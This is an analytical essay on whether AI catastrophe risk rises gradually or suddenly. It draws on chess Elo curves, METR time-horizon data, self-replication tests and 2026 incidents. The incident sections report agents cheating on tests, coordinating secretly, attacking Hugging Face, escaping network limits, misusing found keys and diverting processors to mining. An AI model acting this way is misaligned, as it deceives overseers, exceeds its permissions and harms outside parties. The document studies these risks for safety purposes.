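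Chess programs are the standard example of gradual gains with a sudden effect. They have gained about 50 points a year for 40 years on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Andy Jones of Anthropic points out that a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, but ten years later would have lost 90 per cent.

The Elo formula gives the width of that change. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score per game of

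1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A program that trails by 382 points scores 10 per cent, and one that leads by 382 scores 90 per cent. The change therefore takes about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that pace would take a program only from 19 to 81 per cent, so either programs improved unusually fast in that decade or Jones rounded his figures generously. A grandmaster who played a program every year would have had plenty of warning. One who played in 2000 and not again until 2015 would have had a shock.

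The speed of progress matters as much as the width of the transition. At 500 points a year, the same 760 points would take 18 months, so AI that accelerates AI research could shorten the warning without making the risk curve any steeper. Unlike grandmasters, who may not consult a computer during a game, banks and governments can defend themselves with AI. If attackers gained 50 points a year and defenders 40, the transition would take 76 years.

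Going from likely defeat to likely victory takes a much smaller gain in skill in a long contest than in a single game, because luck evens out over many games. In a match of 101 games without draws, a side that wins 44 per cent of single games has about a one in ten chance of winning the match, while a side that wins 56 per cent has about a nine in ten chance. Moving from 44 to 56 per cent takes a gain of only about 90 Elo points, which is less than two years of progress at the chess programs' pace. The risk curve for an AI takeover could be similarly steep if the outcome depended on hundreds of separate encounters, each shifting the balance a little, but it would be much gentler if the outcome depended on one break-in.

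Jones's other example is the replacement of horses by engines. Engines improved for two centuries after 1700, but for the first 120 years this had little effect on horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, the number of horses in the United States fell by about 90 per cent. Owners presumably faced similar prices for tractors and lorries, so many switched within the same two decades. If most defenders were equally weak, an attacker could likewise overcome many of them within a short period.

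Programming changed even faster. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was somewhat useful to programmers, but coding agents of that period made mistakes that piled up. By November, the company's Claude Opus 4.5 could do much of a programmer's work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the length of task that each model can finish with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length rose from 60 minutes for the earlier model to 320 minutes for the later one, which was ordinary progress for the period.

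Trials with programmers fit this account. Early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down, while newer ones appear to speed them up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. The newer result is uncertain because some developers withheld from the trials the work they most wanted AI for, which probably hid part of the speed-up. Even so, nine months of steady improvement seem to have been enough to reverse the effect. The trials are only loosely comparable to dangerous uses of agents, since the programmers wanted the agents to succeed and nobody was defending against them.

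### The last missing piece

A takeover might require several abilities, such as escaping from the developer's computers, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. Developers could add these one at a time and see no catastrophe until they added the last one. By then the others might be highly developed, so a long delay in one ability could make the final step more dangerous.

Suppose an AI must complete four tasks to cause a catastrophe, and it has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the first three but only a 5 per cent chance of completing the fourth. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent. Raising the fourth chance to 90 per cent lifts the total to 66 per cent, but the total rises only as suddenly as the fourth ability improves, so if that improvement takes ten years, the rise in danger does too.

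People who make this argument often expect the abilities to arrive close together, because they all depend on general intelligence. This would make the change only somewhat more sudden. If four abilities each follow the Elo curve and improve in step, the chance of succeeding at all four rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 590 Elo points, compared with 760 for a single ability.

The argument also assumes that nothing can substitute for the missing ability. An AI that is bad at persuasion might use bribery or blackmail, or find a human accomplice to persuade people for it. Such substitutes would make danger start earlier and rise more gradually. But developers may not know which abilities matter, and they get no warning from the ones they don't track. Language models, for example, became fairly good at persuading other models to abandon their safety rules without being trained to do it.

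### Long chains of steps

A plan with many steps can fail because of one uncorrected mistake, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance that the whole plan succeeds. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q* and needs *n* steps in a row, it succeeds with probability *q*^*n*. Over 50 steps, an agent that is 95 per cent reliable at each step succeeds 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent reliability it succeeds 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

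A rise in reliability from 95 to 99.9 per cent per step looks far larger when measured in errors, which fall from 50 in every thousand steps to one. To raise its chance of finishing a plan from 10 to 90 per cent, an agent has to cut its error rate roughly 22-fold, and the factor is almost the same for a plan of 5,000 steps as for one of 50. If error rates fall by a steady percentage each year, longer plans become possible later than shorter ones, but the move from 10 to 90 per cent takes about as long.

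A single new skill can still produce a quick change. If an agent that is 95 per cent reliable per step learns to catch and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, its reliability rises to 99.5 per cent, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8 to 78 per cent. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested models that were given both the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. The models made more errors when they could see their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

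### The dispute over emergent abilities

The many-step effect helps explain an older dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did much better. Safety researchers worried that a dangerous ability might appear the same way, with no sign of it in the previous model.

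Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of the jumps. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. A model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time writes a correct five-digit number only 33 per cent of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the right one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly as the model got larger. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains.

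This helps forecasting but is less reassuring about harm, because some harms are all or nothing. A thief who has nine of a password's ten characters right can't steal anything until he gets the last one. The victim's losses then jump, even if a score that gives partial credit rises gradually. Partial-credit scoring is still useful, because a tester who counts correct characters can anticipate the jump.

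In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues repeatedly trained the same kind of model from different random starting points. On some tasks, some models learned the skill and others did not, and the proportion that learned it shifted gradually as models grew. A developer that trains only one model at each size may therefore see a sudden leap in ability, even though the probability of learning the skill rises smoothly. The risk curve plots a probability, so it could be smooth even if each individual model were either safe or dangerous.

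A 2026 finding shows that forecasts of a safety-relevant skill can be wrong by years. Models usually work through hard problems in writing, and developers read that writing for signs of bad intentions. One team used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and the team expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the team then estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes this way. The estimate is rough because the model gets nearly everything in the test set right.

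A forecasting error of about three years matters for oversight. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR had judged that reading models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the leading companies' best models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. Models can therefore gain a skill earlier than forecast when oversight depends on their lacking it, even if overall planning ability stays on trend.

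### How long a task agents can finish

The best evidence on the pace of planning comes from METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR gives each agent about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, and usually lets it try each one eight times. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, it then fits a curve in which an agent's chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

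1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 0.6, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.2 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had roughly those figures. Such an agent can complete about half of the tasks that take 12 hours while still failing about one in five that take little more than an hour.

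Horizons have grown exponentially, and faster in recent years. METR put the doubling time at 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a guess made in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March, that guess already looked too low because of Opus 4.6.

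METR published its latest estimates in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range, though METR had by then added longer tasks to the test. The record shows rapid, accelerating growth, with no sign of a single leap from short tasks to long ones.

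Each model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. In the January set, people were timed on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long, The Decoder reported. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Passing more short tasks can even lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to 9 hours, because the fitted curve would have been steeper.

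The times recorded for human testers are a further source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. Another analysis, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, defines the horizon as the task length at which a model's success rate drops to the human rate. This method produces the figure in the title, which is more than 800,000 years. Yet it gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 36 minutes if people with better incentives could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks.

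Each doubling of an AI system's time horizon may not reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. A small improvement could therefore raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger one. A plot of horizons over that first range would have shown a burst of progress that came largely from the choice of tasks.

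Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra unit represents the same increase. If so, whether planning rose gradually or jumped depends partly on the measure used. The probability of a given harm and time do have natural scales, so it makes more sense to ask how many months pass between a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of success at some harmful task than whether ability jumped.

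### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's data might fit a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the time horizon is its half-life. The calculation is the same as the many-step one, with minutes in place of steps. An agent that finishes one-hour tasks half the time would finish two-hour tasks 25 per cent of the time and four-hour tasks about 6 per cent of the time.

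Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on. The chance of success is

0.5^((*t*/*h*)^κ).

This is Ord's model when κ equals one. If κ is below one, an agent's chance of failing in any given minute falls as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it has understood what the task requires. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people, and Ord says Hamilton is probably right. The table shows what each value would mean for an agent with a horizon of one 40-hour week.

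| Length of task | Constant rate (κ = 1) | Falling rate (κ = 0.7) | Human-like (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| 1 week | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 10 weeks | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |
| 50 weeks | practically 0 | 0.002% | 5% |

The models differ little at one week and enormously at ten, where hardly any data exist. A constant failure rate implies that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent one. Opus 4.6's was about a tenth, which is some evidence of a falling rate. But METR found that other reasonable curves lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent AI models by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Together, the largest of those changes would bring Opus 4.6's ratio close to the one-third that Ord's model implies. METR's test on held-out tasks did not settle which curve is better, because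 the Weibull curve predicted results about as well as METR's own.

In Ord's model, the horizon must grow 22-fold for the success rate on a task of fixed length to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. That is about four and a half doublings, or 16 months at the latest pace. With κ at 0.7, the rise takes almost two years, and the shallow curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6 implies more than three. Legislators might find any of these periods short. But developers release new models every few months, so several models that succeeded only some of the time would appear during the rise.

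### Many attempts at one plan

The transition is much shorter if attackers can try many times and need to succeed only once. Suppose 100 agents independently attempt a plan that would take a skilled person 400 hours, and Ord's constant failure rate holds. With a horizon of 40 hours, each attempt has about a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. With a horizon of 73 hours, those chances rise to 2.3 per cent and about 90 per cent. The horizon less than doubles between the two cases, which takes about three months at the latest pace, or between four and five months if κ is 0.7.

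Ordinary tests could easily miss this change. An evaluator who tested the more capable agent on the plan eight times would have an 83 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time. This seems to me the strongest argument that steady progress can bring sudden danger, because it doesn't assume an unexplained leap in ability or agents that improve themselves.

This effect requires attempts that take few resources and are largely independent. Copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, and if all 100 would get stuck at the same point, making 100 attempts barely raises the chance of success. Defenders can also learn from failures. By the time the chance of at least one success reached 10 per cent, there would probably have been dozens of failed attempts, and anyone who noticed them could change passwords, repair software or shut the agents down. The danger is greatest when failures leave no trace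 or all the attempts happen at once.

### From finishing tasks to beating opponents

A time horizon measures success at well-defined tasks, usually with a clear way to check the answer and nobody working against the agent. Real work is often messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed without help 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours. They did much better at monitoring training runs, as the title suggests, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

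Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. For the same models at 80 per cent success, he finds that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as those Google observes. Part of the gap may arise because he infers METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and because some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. But a gap that large is hard to dismiss, so a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks gives little idea of how an agent would handle a 40-hour criminal scheme.

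Agents are also weaker where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees.

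In the first half of 2026, METR found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but did significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. These weaknesses are the most relevant to catastrophe, because an agent needs those skills to win a contest against people trying to stop it. A longer time horizon does not guarantee these skills. If they keep lagging, the risk could stay low while horizons grow from weeks to months. But stealth would then be the last missing skill, and an agent that acquired it would already be able to carry out very long plans.

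## How close AI agents have come to sustaining themselves

To support itself, an AI agent would need to obtain a copy of its weights, pay for or steal computers to run them on, and stay running when people try to remove it. If these abilities arrived together, agents could go from helpless to self-supporting between one model and the next. If they arrived years apart, people would first see agents that had only some of them. By late 2026, laboratory tests and several incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for had provided evidence on each of these abilities.

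### Testing the parts separately

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. *RepliBench* divides replication into four parts: obtaining model weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and staying on those computers for long periods. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, an agent had to open an account with a cloud provider and get through simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it had to set up a working copy of itself on a second machine, and the copy then had to do the same.

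Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted. This scoring is generous. A model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten, but an escaped agent might not get ten attempts at deceiving the same bank.

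The models did best with well-designed interfaces. They could rent suitable servers, handle cryptocurrency payments and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at banks' identity checks, and they struggled to get past realistic protection for weights or to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI's *RepliBench* summary adds that some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, or refused to continue once they noticed the setting was simulated, so a low score did not always mean a lack of ability.

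AISI intended the tests only to identify models that probably cannot replicate on their own because they cannot do all the parts. A model that can do each part might still fail to combine them. Failing a part does not always rule out replication, since a human accomplice could pass the identity check, and an agent that stole its computing power would not need a bank account.

Those scores describe models from early 2025, and later models did much better. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that two leading models had succeeded on more than 60 per cent of its self-replication tests, though the institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to work. An agent that had to get through four stages in a row, with a 60 per cent chance at each and no retries, would succeed about 13 per cent of the time.

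AI agents have also quickly become better at hacking, which they could use to obtain both weights and computers. AISI tests this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

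Copying, by contrast, stopped being a major obstacle early on. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models with public weights could copy themselves. They gave each model software for running commands on a computer and told it to replicate. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in nine of ten.

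Critics reply that this experiment falls far short of ARA, which requires an agent to fund its copies and adapt to obstacles. The weights were stored unprotected on the same computer, someone else had paid for that computer, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. Copying large files and starting a program is routine for a coding agent. The experiment still matters because some people had treated self-copying as a red line in itself. Two years later, there is no known self-supporting population of such models, which suggests that the ability to copy themselves was not the main thing they lacked.

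### Earning a living

Tests of business skill have produced mixed results. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's account, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude gave discounts to staff who asked for them and sold metal cubes at a loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that the shop had mostly stopped losing money after it was given newer models and better tools.

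Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a profit of roughly $625 a month. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 over the year. METR had cited agents' disastrous mistakes with vending machines as a reason for reassurance, but newer agents make a steady if unimpressive profit. However, the money and customers are simulated, and people set up the business for the agent.

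Selling snacks is probably a poor guide to what an agent could earn, because writing software pays better and agents are better at it. But an agent working for itself would still have to find clients, receive payment without a legal identity and compete with companies that openly sell the same models' labour, and none of these tests measured whether it could.

### Agents inside the companies that build them

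An agent that runs on its developer's computers doesn't need to earn money, so what matters is whether it could operate unnoticed and resist removal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored their agents.

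METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust. They could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running once the company made shutting it down a priority. The companies' monitoring caught many cases of bad behaviour, though its quality varied and it could fail.

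"Motive" here means an agent's aim of finishing a task or appearing to have finished it, rather than a wish for independence. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions for this purpose when tasks were hard. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The arrangement had weaknesses as an audit. Any company could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, and each could remove private information about itself. METR also admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Still, the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier agreements.

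METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. On 5 December, the front page of METR's website featured an investigation of an event in July but no second edition of the study.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing several models on hacking problems with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

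METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack that took control of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data.

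The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and that 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found the answers, and hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how to get round the check. The attack did not improve their scores.

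The agents did not sustain themselves, because OpenAI had started them as part of a test and provided their computing power. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the runs ended simultaneously, for reasons METR could not establish. All the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack stopped then, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. Other agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

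The group's project outlasted individual agents, however, because newcomers read what earlier agents had written and continued the work. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. The group grew by recruiting new agents, which OpenAI unknowingly supplied each time it launched another batch of tests.

Agents had built an earlier message board during training in May and June. On about 5 July, OpenAI's security team began repairing the affected system after an outage, and the repair wiped the board, whose importance the team did not know. When tests resumed on 8 July, agents rebuilt it the same day. Deleting the messages had not changed the model, so new agents could find the same trick again.

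Some agents took risks for the group that no agent focused on its own survival would take. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for others. This makes it less likely that individual agents were trying to stay alive. It is less reassuring about groups, because a group can sustain itself even when its members sacrifice themselves, as worker bees do for their hive.

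The incident also bears on Crawley and Tanaka's idea that a large enough group of agents might sustain itself where a small one could not. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. But the group never found a general way to trick the scoring program, and its members sometimes got in one another's way. The evidence supports some gain from working as a group, though METR could not tell how much the coordination helped overall.

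METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

People who agree on these facts still disagree about how to describe them. A sceptic quoted by Scientific American argued that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had basically cheated at the job it was given. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot. Defense One (2026) quoted her describing it as "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases.

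The sceptic is right about the aim, but OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and begun collecting access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is close to what we would expect from Carlsmith's argument, because such resources are useful for almost any goal, including passing a test.

The operation was also much bigger than the small rogue deployments METR had considered plausible in the spring, although OpenAI had authorized the individual runs, just not what the agents did in them. METR's other finding proved more accurate. The agents went unnoticed while nobody was looking for them, but within a day of the alert, OpenAI's staff had uncovered their activity and linked it to the Hugging Face attack.

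### Smaller incidents

Later that month, AISI had its own incident while testing seven models on a hacking challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

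The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents had been trying to solve the challenge, and faulty instructions sometimes made it look impossible to solve legitimately. They ran on AISI's machines throughout and did not try to break out of the sealed part of its system. As at OpenAI, the agents' work remained after they had stopped running, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left in public.

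In September, a research model at OpenAI got onto the internet from a training task that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. It was trying to answer a research question and used a gap in the network filters to query an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

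This was the least ambitious of the three incidents, and the agent gained nothing that would have helped it survive. But it led to the broadest response because OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. It resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

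In other cases from the summer, agents used whatever access they came across. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that found developers' keys and used them to collect publicly available government data. Other agents posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

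### Pieces that have not come together

The record looks much more like a set of partial abilities than a single threshold being crossed. By late 2026, agents could break into well-run companies, find working passwords, divide work among hundreds of participants and keep a project going as individual agents came and went. The agents did not cover their own costs in any of the three main incidents, and all three ended when the runs did. Agents became skilled at break-ins while they were still mediocre at running a business, an order few people would have guessed from the 2023 definition of ARA, which put making money first.

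An agent called ROME has come closest to raising its own funds. It secretly diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency during its own training, according to *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions*. Mining turns computing power into money without a customer or an employer. But ROME was using its developers' processors, so it would have lost this income as soon as they cut off its access.

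Agents have also shown some ability to adapt when their content is removed. In June, OpenAI agents added about 17,000 posts to a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous ten years. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". This was a sensible response to the deletions, but it preserved only some notes, not the means to run a model.

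How long rogue agents could last depends heavily on how soon people notice them, and detection times have so far varied widely. Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The search found three cases but missed a fourth, from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

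| Incident | Time before anyone raised the alarm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in an outside system, January | About 7 months | The test run had already finished |
| OpenAI agents' rebuilt message board, July | 11 days | Many runs ended unexplained, then staff stopped the rest |
| AISI's hacking challenge, July | 3 days | Staff stopped all runs within an hour |
| OpenAI research model, September | 15 minutes | Staff stopped the run after nearly 3 hours |

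These delays suggest changing the simple growth model, which assumes that people shut down a fixed share of copies every month. In practice, people seem to shut down almost none until they notice a problem, and then nearly all that they can reach. The danger therefore depends on how far a population could spread before then. A population that supported itself through legitimate work and grew by 5 per cent a month would grow by less than 2 per cent in 11 days. One that spread by breaking into computers and doubled every day would grow from one copy to about 2,000 in the same time. Slow detection is therefore much more dangerous when agents spread by breaking into computers, which recent agents have proved good at doing.

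An AI agent that stole resources would still need a copy of its own weights and machines powerful enough to run them. In RepliBench, realistic protection for weights was among the main obstacles, and OpenAI tightened access to its models' weights after July. That obstacle does not exist for a model whose weights are public. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack. Anyone could then start such an open model on rented computers, where its developer could not shut it down. It would still be uncertain whether the model could find enough suitable hardware and how quickly the hardware's owners would notice.

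The record so far suggests that the skills an agent needs to sustain itself do not all arrive at once. A sharp runaway point is still possible, because a population of agents can go from shrinking to growing even when the underlying skills improve gradually. About 19 months passed between Fudan's copying experiment and the July attacks, which gave people time to study agents with only some of these skills, though in several cases they learned what the agents could do only after the agents had done it.

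## Thresholds in developers' safety policies and in proposed law

AI companies had to decide when to tighten their precautions long before most of this evidence existed. Since 2023, the leading companies have published safety policies that name abilities they would find alarming in a model, called capability thresholds. Each company tests its new models for these abilities. If a model has one, or the tests can't rule it out, the company is supposed to guard the weights more closely, restrict how people use the model, or produce better evidence that it is safe. A capability threshold is a decision line, and need not mark a point where the danger itself changes.

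### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A risk threshold directly states how much danger is acceptable by setting a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A company's promise to act once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon sets no such limit.

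Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people ultimately want to avoid. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability that AI will cause a given harm, whereas testers can check with some confidence whether a model can do a task. They therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions. They add that regulators are ultimately more legitimate judges than companies of how much risk the public should bear.

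The risk curve converts a limit on acceptable risk into a limit on planning ability. In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe over ten years starts at 0.01 per cent and triples with each level of planning ability. People who would accept at most 0.1 per cent should set the limit at level 2, where the chance is 0.09 per cent. If the true chance is three times their estimate, they should set it at level 1. People who would accept 1 per cent should set it at level 4.

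Where risk rises steeply, knowing where the rise begins matters more than agreeing on how much risk to accept. At the concrete dam, the chance of a flood went from slight to near certain within a metre and a half, so a cautious town and a reckless one would paint their marks at almost the same height. But either town could be flooded if it misjudged the start of the rise by two metres. Where risk rises gradually, the position of the line depends mostly on how much risk people will tolerate.

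A capability threshold is valid only for the defences assumed when it was set. Better monitoring reduces the risk at every level of capability and would justify a higher threshold, while giving agents more passwords increases that risk and would justify a lower one.

### The case for tripwires

A threshold can be useful even if risk rises smoothly. Most American states set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08 per cent and Utah sets it at 0.05, although crash risk does not jump at either figure. With a fixed limit, drivers know what to avoid and the police know when to act.

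Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues for AI tripwires in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (both 2024). He defines a tripwire as an ability that triggers a commitment the company made beforehand. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must prevent customers from easily getting that help or delay the release.

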